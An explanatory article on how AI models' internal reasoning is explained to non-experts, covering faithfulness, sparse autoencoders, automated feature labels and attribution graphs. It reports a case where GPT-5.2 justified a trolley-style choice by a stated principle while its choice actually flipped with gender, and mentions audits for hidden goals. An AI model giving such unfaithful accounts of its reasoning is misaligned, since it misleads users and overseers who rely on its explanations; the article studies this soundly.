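# Explaining a model's reasoning to non-experts in text and knowledge graphs

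## What it means to explain a model's reasoning

Explaining a model's reasoning means giving a person an account of how an AI model arrived at its output. Most of the work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and produce more of it one word at a time. To do this, they do arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why a model gave one answer rather than another. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability study these numbers, and some try to describe what they find in sentences or labelled diagrams that people without technical training can follow. But an explanation can be easy to read and still be wrong about the model, and its reader usually has no way to tell.

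### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into words or pieces of words and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that in "the dog barked because it was hungry" the list at "it" can pick up something about the dog. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

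$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the output of the previous layer, and $h'_\ell$ is that output plus what attention adds. The list of numbers at one layer and one word position is called an activation. Since each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, the activation at layer 20 is the starting list plus everything the twenty layers have added. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score for every word in its vocabulary, picks a word with a high score, appends it to the text and starts again.

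An activation usually contains thousands of numbers, most of which don't stand for a single concept such as "blue". Individual neurons, the units inside the model, often respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so the concepts have to share them. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis because such neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

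### Features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers have had more luck with directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list, say a little more in slot 3, a lot less in slot 412, and so on through all the slots. The more of that pattern an activation contains, the more strongly the direction is present. A direction that tends to correspond to one recognisable concept is a feature, and on this view an activation is roughly a weighted sum of features:

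$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is a feature and $\alpha_i$ its strength. To take invented numbers, the activation at the word "Dallas" might be 4.1 parts "Texas", 2.6 parts "large city" and 0.9 parts "American football", with something left over. The approximation works well for some concepts and badly for others, since models also store information in curved or otherwise more complicated shapes.

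Nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that learns them from a large collection of activations taken from one place in the model. Its first half converts an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, nearly all of it zeros. Its second half rebuilds the activation from $z$, giving $\hat{h}$. Training makes the following quantity small:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

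The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises switching on many features at once. Because each activation is rebuilt from only a few features, each feature tends to represent something fairly specific. The reconstruction is never exact. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 16,384 features on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, and its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the real activations, where 1 would mean an identical direction.

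A sparse autoencoder (SAE) outputs a list of numbered features with strengths, such as "feature 9071: 4.1". A person or another model then names each feature by looking at the texts where it is active, and this step can introduce errors of its own. Some features may have no good name, because a model can track distinctions for which people have no word. Anthropic, which makes Claude, concedes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that SAEs and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, still produce "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret". The paper introduces a method in which a language model writes prose about an activation directly.

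### Who the readers are and what they want

Explanations of a model's reasoning have different audiences. Someone using a chatbot wants to know whether and how to rely on its answer (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). A clinician looking at a predicted diagnosis has the same question with more at stake, and may want to know whether the prediction depended on the patient's chest pain or only on their age. Auditors care less about any single answer and look for tendencies that the model's outputs don't show, such as a hidden goal. A regulator has to judge whether a system follows the rules for everyone it is applied to, which no explanation of one case can settle.

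Some people want an explanation so that they can contest a decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit automatically. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), held that she had a right to an explanation that would let her understand the decision and challenge it. According to a passage quoted by the data protection site datenschutz notizen, the firm must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must therefore be both readable and accurate about the system. Most of the difficulty in this field comes from producing explanations that are readable but not accurate.

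### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the definitions of these two properties that researchers still use. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A text generator trained on human-written explanations learns what good explanations sound like, but nothing in its training ties them to the computation of the model it is attached to. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation she takes to be the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since it would not put her on guard as one that sounded wrong would.

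An explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its decision. Suppose a loan model refuses an applicant with an income of £31,000, and the letter she receives says her income is too low for the amount requested. A tester then changes only the postcode on the application, and the model approves the loan, so the letter left out a factor that decided the case. When the tester restores the original postcode and raises the income to £60,000, the model still refuses, which shows that low income was not the reason for the refusal, at least for this applicant.

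Real models do this too. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, even though only the genders had changed and the principle it had stated doesn't take gender into account.

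Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject testing whether people make better decisions with explanations than without, because an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and would make better decisions without learning anything true about how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg think faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so readers need to know how far they can trust it and for which kinds of input.

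### Four claims and their tests

Explanations cause confusion partly because one sentence can be taken in several ways. "The applicant's income is low" might describe the application form, the model's internals, or the cause of the refusal. The table separates four claims, using the loan model again.

| Claim | In the loan case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| True of the input | The application gives an income of £31,000 | Read the application |
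| Encoded in the activation | The model's activations contain the applicant's income | Try to read the income out of activations from new applications |
| Used by the model | The income information pushed the model towards refusal | Change that information inside the model and see whether the decision moves |
| Predictive | With an income of £60,000 the model would approve | Change the income on the form and run the model again |

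In the invented case, the first claim is true, the second is very likely true, and the fourth is false. An explanation can therefore get every checkable fact about the application right and still mislead the applicant about the refusal.

Testing the second claim usually takes a probe, a simple classifier that learns to recover information from activations. If it does much better than guessing on activations it hasn't seen before, the information is there. But a probe only shows what somebody could read out of the model, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the model itself relied on what their probes found. A probe of BERT, an early Google language model that predicts words from their context, could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. The researchers then erased every direction in the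 activations that such a probe could use, and BERT's word-prediction accuracy stayed at 94%. When they erased information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), accuracy fell from 94% to 62%, while erasing the same number of random directions only lowered it to 90%. BERT was using parts of speech but not phrase boundaries at that point in the network, though it may have needed the boundaries in earlier layers.

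In this kind of test, called an intervention, researchers deliberately change an internal state and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The random erasure matters as much as the targeted one because almost any damage to a model will change something. Tiwari and colleagues took the same approach to a probe that reads out whether Gemma 2 treats a statement as true. Some of the SAE features that the probe relied on also strongly influenced the model's answers. Removing those features flipped up to 27% of its true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. In repeat runs the gap was much smaller, at 10.5% against 5.9%, but the order was the same every time.

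Interventions can mislead as well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where pushing an activation along a direction changed the answer as researchers expected, but through a pathway that is inactive when the model runs normally, so their explanation was wrong. The opposite mistake is to see no effect and conclude that the model doesn't use the information. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), probes identified with 100% accuracy which task a model had picked up from examples in its prompt, yet changing the activation at any one position had no effect. The information was spread over many positions, and nearly all of them had to be changed together. Effects may also fail to carry over to other wordings. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) edited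 features that predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and found that the same edit could help or hurt depending on the prompt format and the order of the options.

The fourth claim is the easiest for an outsider to check because it needs no access to the model's internals. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts. They attributed the error to the names of two parameters, "max" and "min", which they said misled the model. If so, neutral names should help. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. This is good evidence about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model.

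Mayne and colleagues turned the idea into a score. An observer predicts how a model will answer a slightly altered question, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise the observers' prediction accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%, because they have removed a quarter of the errors. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, so the models' explanations of themselves carry information. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. The observers were other language models, so the figures don't show how much a human reader would gain.

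Knowing what a model's activations encode does not necessarily help predict its behaviour. When Karvonen and colleagues let an AI agent use three tools that read activations, the agent got no better at predicting which prompt edits would change a model's behaviour. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never indicated that one caused the other, which was the information the agent needed.

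### Knowledge graphs

Some explanations take the form of a graph instead of prose. A knowledge graph is a set of things joined by labelled relations, and its basic unit is the triple, which consists of two things and the relation between them:

- Dallas, located in, Texas
- Texas, has capital, Austin
- Austin, lies on, Colorado River

Anyone who follows the first two triples in order can work out the capital of the state that contains Dallas and point to each step. *Knowledge Graphs* (Mohamed, Farah and colleagues, 2025) traces knowledge graphs to the semantic networks of the 1960s. The name caught on in 2012, when Google launched its Knowledge Graph to improve search results. Wikidata and DBpedia are large public examples.

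All of these exist outside any language model. A developer can look up relevant triples in one, add them to a model's prompt, and then show the user the path that supports the answer. Researchers can also build a graph from a model's internals, with features as the points and arrows showing how one feature influences another. The two kinds of graph may look almost identical, but an arrow from "Texas" to "Austin" in Wikidata records a fact about Texas, whereas in a graph of internals it means that activity in the "Texas" feature raised activity in the "Austin" feature while the model was answering. The Wikidata arrow can be wrong about geography and the other arrow about the model, so they need different checks. A path through an outside graph may be correct at every step and still have played no part in the answer, particularly if the software found it afterwards. A tester can find out by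 changing a triple before the model sees it, for example to make Houston the capital of Texas, and checking whether the answer changes to match. For a graph of internals, the tester has to suppress the "Texas" feature and see whether "Austin" weakens.

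## One-sentence labels for neurons and features

Suppressing a "Texas" feature tests an explanation only if the feature has to do with Texas, and somebody has to work that out first. A large model has far more neurons and features than people can inspect by hand, so since 2023 researchers have mostly used another language model to label them. Each label is a phrase, such as "days of the week", or a single sentence. Researchers who draw graphs of a model's internals also label groups of features and the links between them, so any errors in the labels carry over into longer explanations.

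### How GPT-4 labelled GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-2 XL first processes 50,000 passages. GPT-4 then receives the 20 passages that activate a neuron most, along with the neuron's activity on each word, and writes a short label. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives the label and some test passages, but not the real activity, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

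Here is a small example with invented values, for one neuron, six words and two candidate labels:

| Word | Real activity | Predicted from "days of the week" | Predicted from "words about time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| met | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| after | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| lunch | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Writing $a_t$ for the real activity on word $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ for the prediction, and a bar for an average, the score is

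$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

For "words about time", the real values average 2 and the predictions average 3. The top of the fraction is 48 and the bottom is 62, so the score is 0.77. The label "days of the week" scores 0.97. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

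GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons. According to *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper, over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The average was 0.16 in a sample of 400 neurons that Chen (2026) examined in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. Human-written labels were better than GPT-4's, and scores dropped sharply when the model under study was larger. Labelling is hard partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. When Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to label, the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.72. The search optimised for the score itself, which accounts for some of the gain, but the result was an early sign that directions might be easier to label than neurons.

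### Testing the best labels on new inputs

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the highest-scoring labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Roughly 1,700 labels, about 0.6% of the total, scored 0.8 or more, and the researchers checked a random sample of 300 of these for two kinds of error. First, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of these words and phrases. The researchers then searched a large collection of text for words on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged that the label covered 50% of them.

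One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels had an accuracy of 0.56 on the combined measure, compared with zero when they were paired with random neurons, so they had some value. But the score did not predict which of the 300 labels were accurate. The correlation was −0.1, though all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and a relation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

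In the second half of the study, the researchers tested whether labels identify neurons that the model uses. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". They take the neurons with labels about years and replace their activity with that from a prompt mentioning 2000. If those neurons supply the year, the model should now answer 2001. The tasks they tested included converting units, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capitals. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. The labels did better than chance only on numbers.

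Huang and colleagues also chose neurons a third way, by measuring how active they were on the relevant words, and these neurons had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. So the model did use some of its neurons for these concepts, but the labels failed to identify them. The researchers never found a single neuron that could change the model's behaviour on its own, which suggests that individual neurons were a poor choice for labelling.

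### How a wrong label gets a high score

A partly wrong label can score well because the test passages rarely include the cases it gets wrong. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The score is based on ten passages, the five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", so the label does well on them, and its mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in the random five. If 1% of passages contain "2001", the chance of that is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 5%. The other 95% of the time, the label can get a perfect score even though the neuron never fires on half of what the label covers.

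Top examples also show only a narrow part of what a unit responds to. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that labels written from top examples were concise and specific but did badly on passages where the feature was only weakly active. Drawing examples from the whole range of activity helped, although some of the resulting labels were too broad to mean much.

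A label may also name the wrong property, because the passages that activate a unit tend to have several in common. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, looked at features in Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content, such as "political leaders". If the label is right, the feature should also be active on the same sentence in Serbian. At layer 53, the features missed 7% of reworded English sentences and 30% of Serbian ones. Karne chose features that worked in English, which accounts for part of that gap. A better comparison is between Serbian's two alphabets, which convert into each other letter by letter. The features missed 26% of sentences in Latin script and 35% of the same sentences in Cyrillic, and nothing in the labels indicated that script mattered. Labels written by Claude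 Sonnet and by the cheaper Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same results, so a stronger labelling model may not help much.

Even a label that describes exactly which inputs activate a unit leaves out how the unit affects the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, but its label and score would be the same in both cases. Bills and colleagues also devised a causal score, in which they replaced the neuron's activity with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the model's output changed. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation.

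The wording of the labels can also be vague. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". That could mean Italian food in general or pizza toppings, and a reader can't tell which. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, but that wouldn't help most of the people who want explanations.

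### Labels based on effects

If labels fail to describe what a unit does, one answer is to write them from its effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The cheaper one uses the matrix $W_U$ with which a model turns its final activation into a score for every word. Applying it to the feature's own direction $v_f$ gives

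$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

where LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the model applies anyway. The largest entries of $w$ belong to the words that the feature promotes most. The other method turns the feature up while the model processes 32 random prompts, and records which words' scores change most. In both cases GPT-4o mini writes a label from the list of words.

One of their features is active on text about business and financial competition, and it promotes words about war. Neither description alone would make a good label, but together they suggest the feature helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

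To compare the methods, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put about 12,000 neurons and features through two tests. In the input test, another model writes sentences that should activate the feature, according to its label, and sentences that shouldn't. The label passes if the first set activates the feature more. In the output test, the researchers turn up the feature while the model writes, do the same with two other features, and ask a judge model which of the three batches of text matches the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Labels based on passages that activate the feature generally did better on the input test, and labels based on the feature's effects did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 points. Combining the sources did best overall. When the researchers compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, 41% of the pairs clearly matched and 13%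 had no apparent connection. In the rest, one label was more general than the other or added something to it. Labels based on effects can only describe effects that show up as particular words.

Paulo and colleagues built an open-source system that labels large numbers of SAE features with Llama 3.1 70B, at an estimated cost of $200 per million features. They replaced the simulator with cheaper yes-or-no tests. One of these, called fuzzing, marks some words in a passage and asks a model whether they fit the label. SAE features scored significantly higher than neurons. Fuzzing scores correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.69).

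They also measured how well labels describe what happens when someone turns a feature up. Features with high fuzzing scores did slightly worse on this measure, on average. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Discarding the features with the lowest fuzzing scores would probably lose some whose effects are easy to describe.

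### How labels score now

The most recent figures come from Chen's December 2026 study of 500 features in the small version of GPT-2, which used labels and fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features. The scoring models were right 84% of the time, averaged over passages where the feature was active and passages where it wasn't, so guessing would give 50%.

Chen found a rule that gets 97% on this test while ignoring the label. The software that prepares the test marks more words in inactive passages (3.6 on average) than in active ones (1.9), so anyone who knows how many marks inactive passages carry can identify most of them by counting. When Chen evened out the marks, the rule's accuracy fell to chance, while that of a Llama scorer hardly changed, so the scorer apparently hadn't been relying on the marks. Still, a high score on the original test is weak evidence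 that a label is good, because a rule can get one without using the label.

Chen also ran a fairer version of the simulation test, on ordinary web text cut at random points. Jev, a commercial model built to choose between fixed answers, reached a correlation of 0.33 when given the right labels and 0.01 when given shuffled ones. So the labels carry information about when a feature is active but leave most of the variation unexplained. Chen cites two other 2026 studies in which SAEs scored close to normally trained ones even though either the model's weights or the SAE's feature directions were random. A model with random weights hasn't learned anything, so a high score can't show that a label describes something the model learned.

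### What happens when the feature is removed

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's label as a hypothesis about its behaviour, and several 2026 studies test that hypothesis by removing features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what should be the easiest case, features that respond to one particular word. In GPT-2 small, the automatic label contained that word for only 64% of these features. Across several models and SAEs, removing such features significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of the 208 layers tested. But the effect depended heavily on who had trained the SAE. With the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the word returned almost to its old rank 96 to 98% of the time, evidently because other parts of the model compensated. The same label can therefore be right for two features that the model depends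 on to very different degrees.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) found that only about a quarter of features in Gemma 2 promote a coherent group of words, though the share depends on the cut-offs used. Removing these features in the 9B model changed the score of the expected word far more than removing comparable features from the same layer. Some of the features that don't promote a coherent group of words may instead influence attention, which a label made of topics and words would not describe.

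A feature can respond clearly to one concept and still matter little to the model's output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small as it completed sentences in which one person gives something to another. Some features responded strongly to a single name. The model was still right on 98% of prompts after fifteen of them were removed at once, and removing a feature tended to have less effect if it was more selective for its name.

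Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why observing a feature's activity isn't enough to predict the effect of removing it. Ordinary prompts only show how a model behaves on the activations they produce, and removing a feature can create activations that none of those prompts produce. In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first on the activity data barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. Over many such removals, a prediction fitted to the features' activity got the direction of the change right in 17 to 35% of cases. A prediction from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation, was right in 91 to 97%. Computing the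 gradient takes one extra pass through the model per prompt, so anyone publishing labels could report a feature's estimated effect next to its label.

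## A two-step geography question traced as a graph and put into words

A model's answer comes from many features acting on one another, so even a perfect label for each feature wouldn't explain it. Researchers at Anthropic therefore use attribution graphs, whose arrows estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The best-known example is a geography question from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

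Most people would reach the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model may do the same, or it may have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training data. The answer is "Austin" either way, so the researchers had to look inside the model to tell which it did.

### A more readable stand-in

The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Because the model's own neurons are hard to label, the paper builds and traces a replacement model, a copy in which more readable parts called transcoders do the work of the MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the activation it receives. Its features can therefore stand in for a step of the computation.

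Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activities at layer $\ell'$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where each matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds what the features of one layer write to another. Training works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder, except that the target is the real MLP output. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical word.

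On its own, this copy is a poor match for the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested a copy of a small 18-layer model on prompts that the original got right without being very confident, and it chose the same next word only half the time. So they patch the copy for each prompt, using the original model's attention patterns and adding error nodes that supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. The patched copy gives exactly the original's output, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, because the corrections are specific to it. The match is also weak evidence that the two models work alike, because large enough corrections would make any copy match.

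### Computing the arrows

Once the attention patterns are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the later feature's input rises for each unit of that activity, counting only routes that don't pass through a third feature. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

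Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has activity 5 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.6, so it contributes 3.0. A "state" feature with activity 2 and weight 0.4 contributes 0.8. An error node, which represents a part of the computation that nobody can label, adds 0.5, and a feature for foreign countries subtracts 0.3. The total input to "Texas" is 4.0, most of it from "Dallas".

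The full graph also has points for the words of the prompt and for the likeliest answers, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by estimating each point's influence on the answer along every path. They convert the arrows into shares, ignoring plus and minus signs, so that the shares entering each point add up to 1, and then multiply the shares along a path. If "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", that path has a strength of 0.3. With all the shares in a matrix $M$, the sum over paths of every length is

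$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The default setting typically removes nine points in ten and about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained. How much to remove is up to the researcher. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show graphs with 236, 137, 55 and 27 points. A completeness score, which estimates how much of the input to the important points comes from features still in the graph, falls from 0.87 to 0.83, 0.70 and 0.58.

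A pruned graph is often far too big to read. The researchers look at texts that activate each remaining feature, name the feature by hand, and merge features that play a similar role into supernodes, each shown as one labelled box. The grouping holds only for the prompt being studied. For example, one feature in the "Texas" supernode responds to text about law and government in Texas, and the researchers include it because only the Texas part matters for this prompt. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

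### The path from Dallas to Austin

In the finished diagram, boxes named "say" contain features that raise the score of a word or a type of word. The main arrows are:

- "Dallas" to "Texas"
- "capital" to "say a capital"
- "Texas" and "say a capital" to "say Austin"
- "say Austin" to the answer, Austin

A person could put this into words as "The model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then named the capital of Texas." The graph supports that sentence, but it also contains arrows that run directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model took both steps and used a shortcut at the same time. Somebody who read only the sentence would have no reason to suspect the shortcut. Adding "It also links Dallas to Austin directly" would fix this, but most graphs contain many parallel paths, and somebody has to decide which ones to mention.

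### Replacing Texas with California

All of this describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues also changed activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, having fixed the labels and supernodes beforehand. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, "Texas" and "say Austin" weakened while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely alone. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. The diagram keeps these parts of the question apart, and the researchers could disturb them separately in the real model.

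If the model first identifies the state and then finds its capital, changing the state should change the answer. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Since the prompt still contained "Dallas", a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this. Switching on features for places that aren't US states could also change the answer, although they sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

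The swap is good evidence that the model can get from a state to its capital through these features, but weaker evidence of how much it relied on them for the original answer, because researchers choose how strongly to change the features. Ameisen and colleagues also say they typically try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. Some of the internal changes are guaranteed to match the graph, because the method holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

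In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, with what happened when they removed the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fair guide to which effects are large. But when the researchers made the same change in the stand-in and the original model, the results were similar one layer later and differed more with each layer after that. An arrow between distant layers is therefore less certain than one between neighbouring layers, though both look the same in a diagram.

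### ADAG: labels without a human

Reading a graph takes a trained researcher one to two hours, and testing it can take longer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping and the labelling. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and traced its own neurons instead of transcoder features. This avoids the errors of a transcoder, although the contributions are still estimates that treat parts of the model as simpler than they are. The contribution of a neuron to an answer is

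$$\text{contribution} = m \times \frac{\partial s}{\partial m}$$

where $m$ is the neuron's activity, $s$ is the score of the answer, and the fraction is the gradient. If a neuron has an activity of 2 and each extra unit would raise the score of "Austin" by 0.3, its contribution is 0.6.

ADAG describes each neuron by two lists. One records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer. The usual labels, by contrast, ignore the prompt under study. Two neurons belong together if both lists are similar. With $a$ for the similarity of their inputs and $c$ for the similarity of their effects, ADAG scores the pair on each prompt as

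$$S = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

and averages over prompts. Two neurons that respond to nearly the same words ($a = 0.9$) but push towards different answers ($c = 0.1$) score 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give them 0.5. A negative similarity counts as zero. This matters because neurons driven by the same words often have opposite effects, and a box containing both would be misleading.

Language models then write the labels. For each cluster, an explainer model proposes descriptions of the inputs and of the effects, and a simulator model scores them, as in OpenAI's work on GPT-2. ADAG keeps the best description of each kind, and Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the two into a short label such as "Dallas Texas".

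Arora and colleagues tested the descriptions on eight supernodes that people had already put together for the Dallas question. An expert also wrote descriptions from the same material the explainer saw, and the simulator scored both sets. The table shows the scores for four supernodes and the mean for all eight, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Supernode | Inputs, human | Inputs, ADAG | Effects, human | Effects, ADAG |
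|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

ADAG matched the expert at describing inputs and did much better at describing effects. But the comparison favours ADAG, which wrote twenty descriptions of each kind and kept the highest-scoring one. Claude Haiku 4.5 also both wrote and scored the descriptions of effects, and it may work better with its own phrasing. For inputs, where ADAG had no advantage, one model wrote the descriptions and a separately trained model scored them. The scores measure how useful a description is to a simulator, and nobody asked human readers which descriptions they understood better.

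Arora and colleagues then ran the whole pipeline on many questions of this form, using 64 clusters, a number they chose by hand. Llama answers the Dallas question with "Austin" at 96.5% probability. Switching off the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" at 93.4%, as if it had taken the first step and skipped the second. Most other clusters had little effect on their own. On another question, the model preferred "Georgia" to the correct answer, "Atlanta". Switching off a cluster labelled "state name bias" put "Atlanta" first, at 43.6%, so in this case the label gave a usable hint about why the model was wrong.

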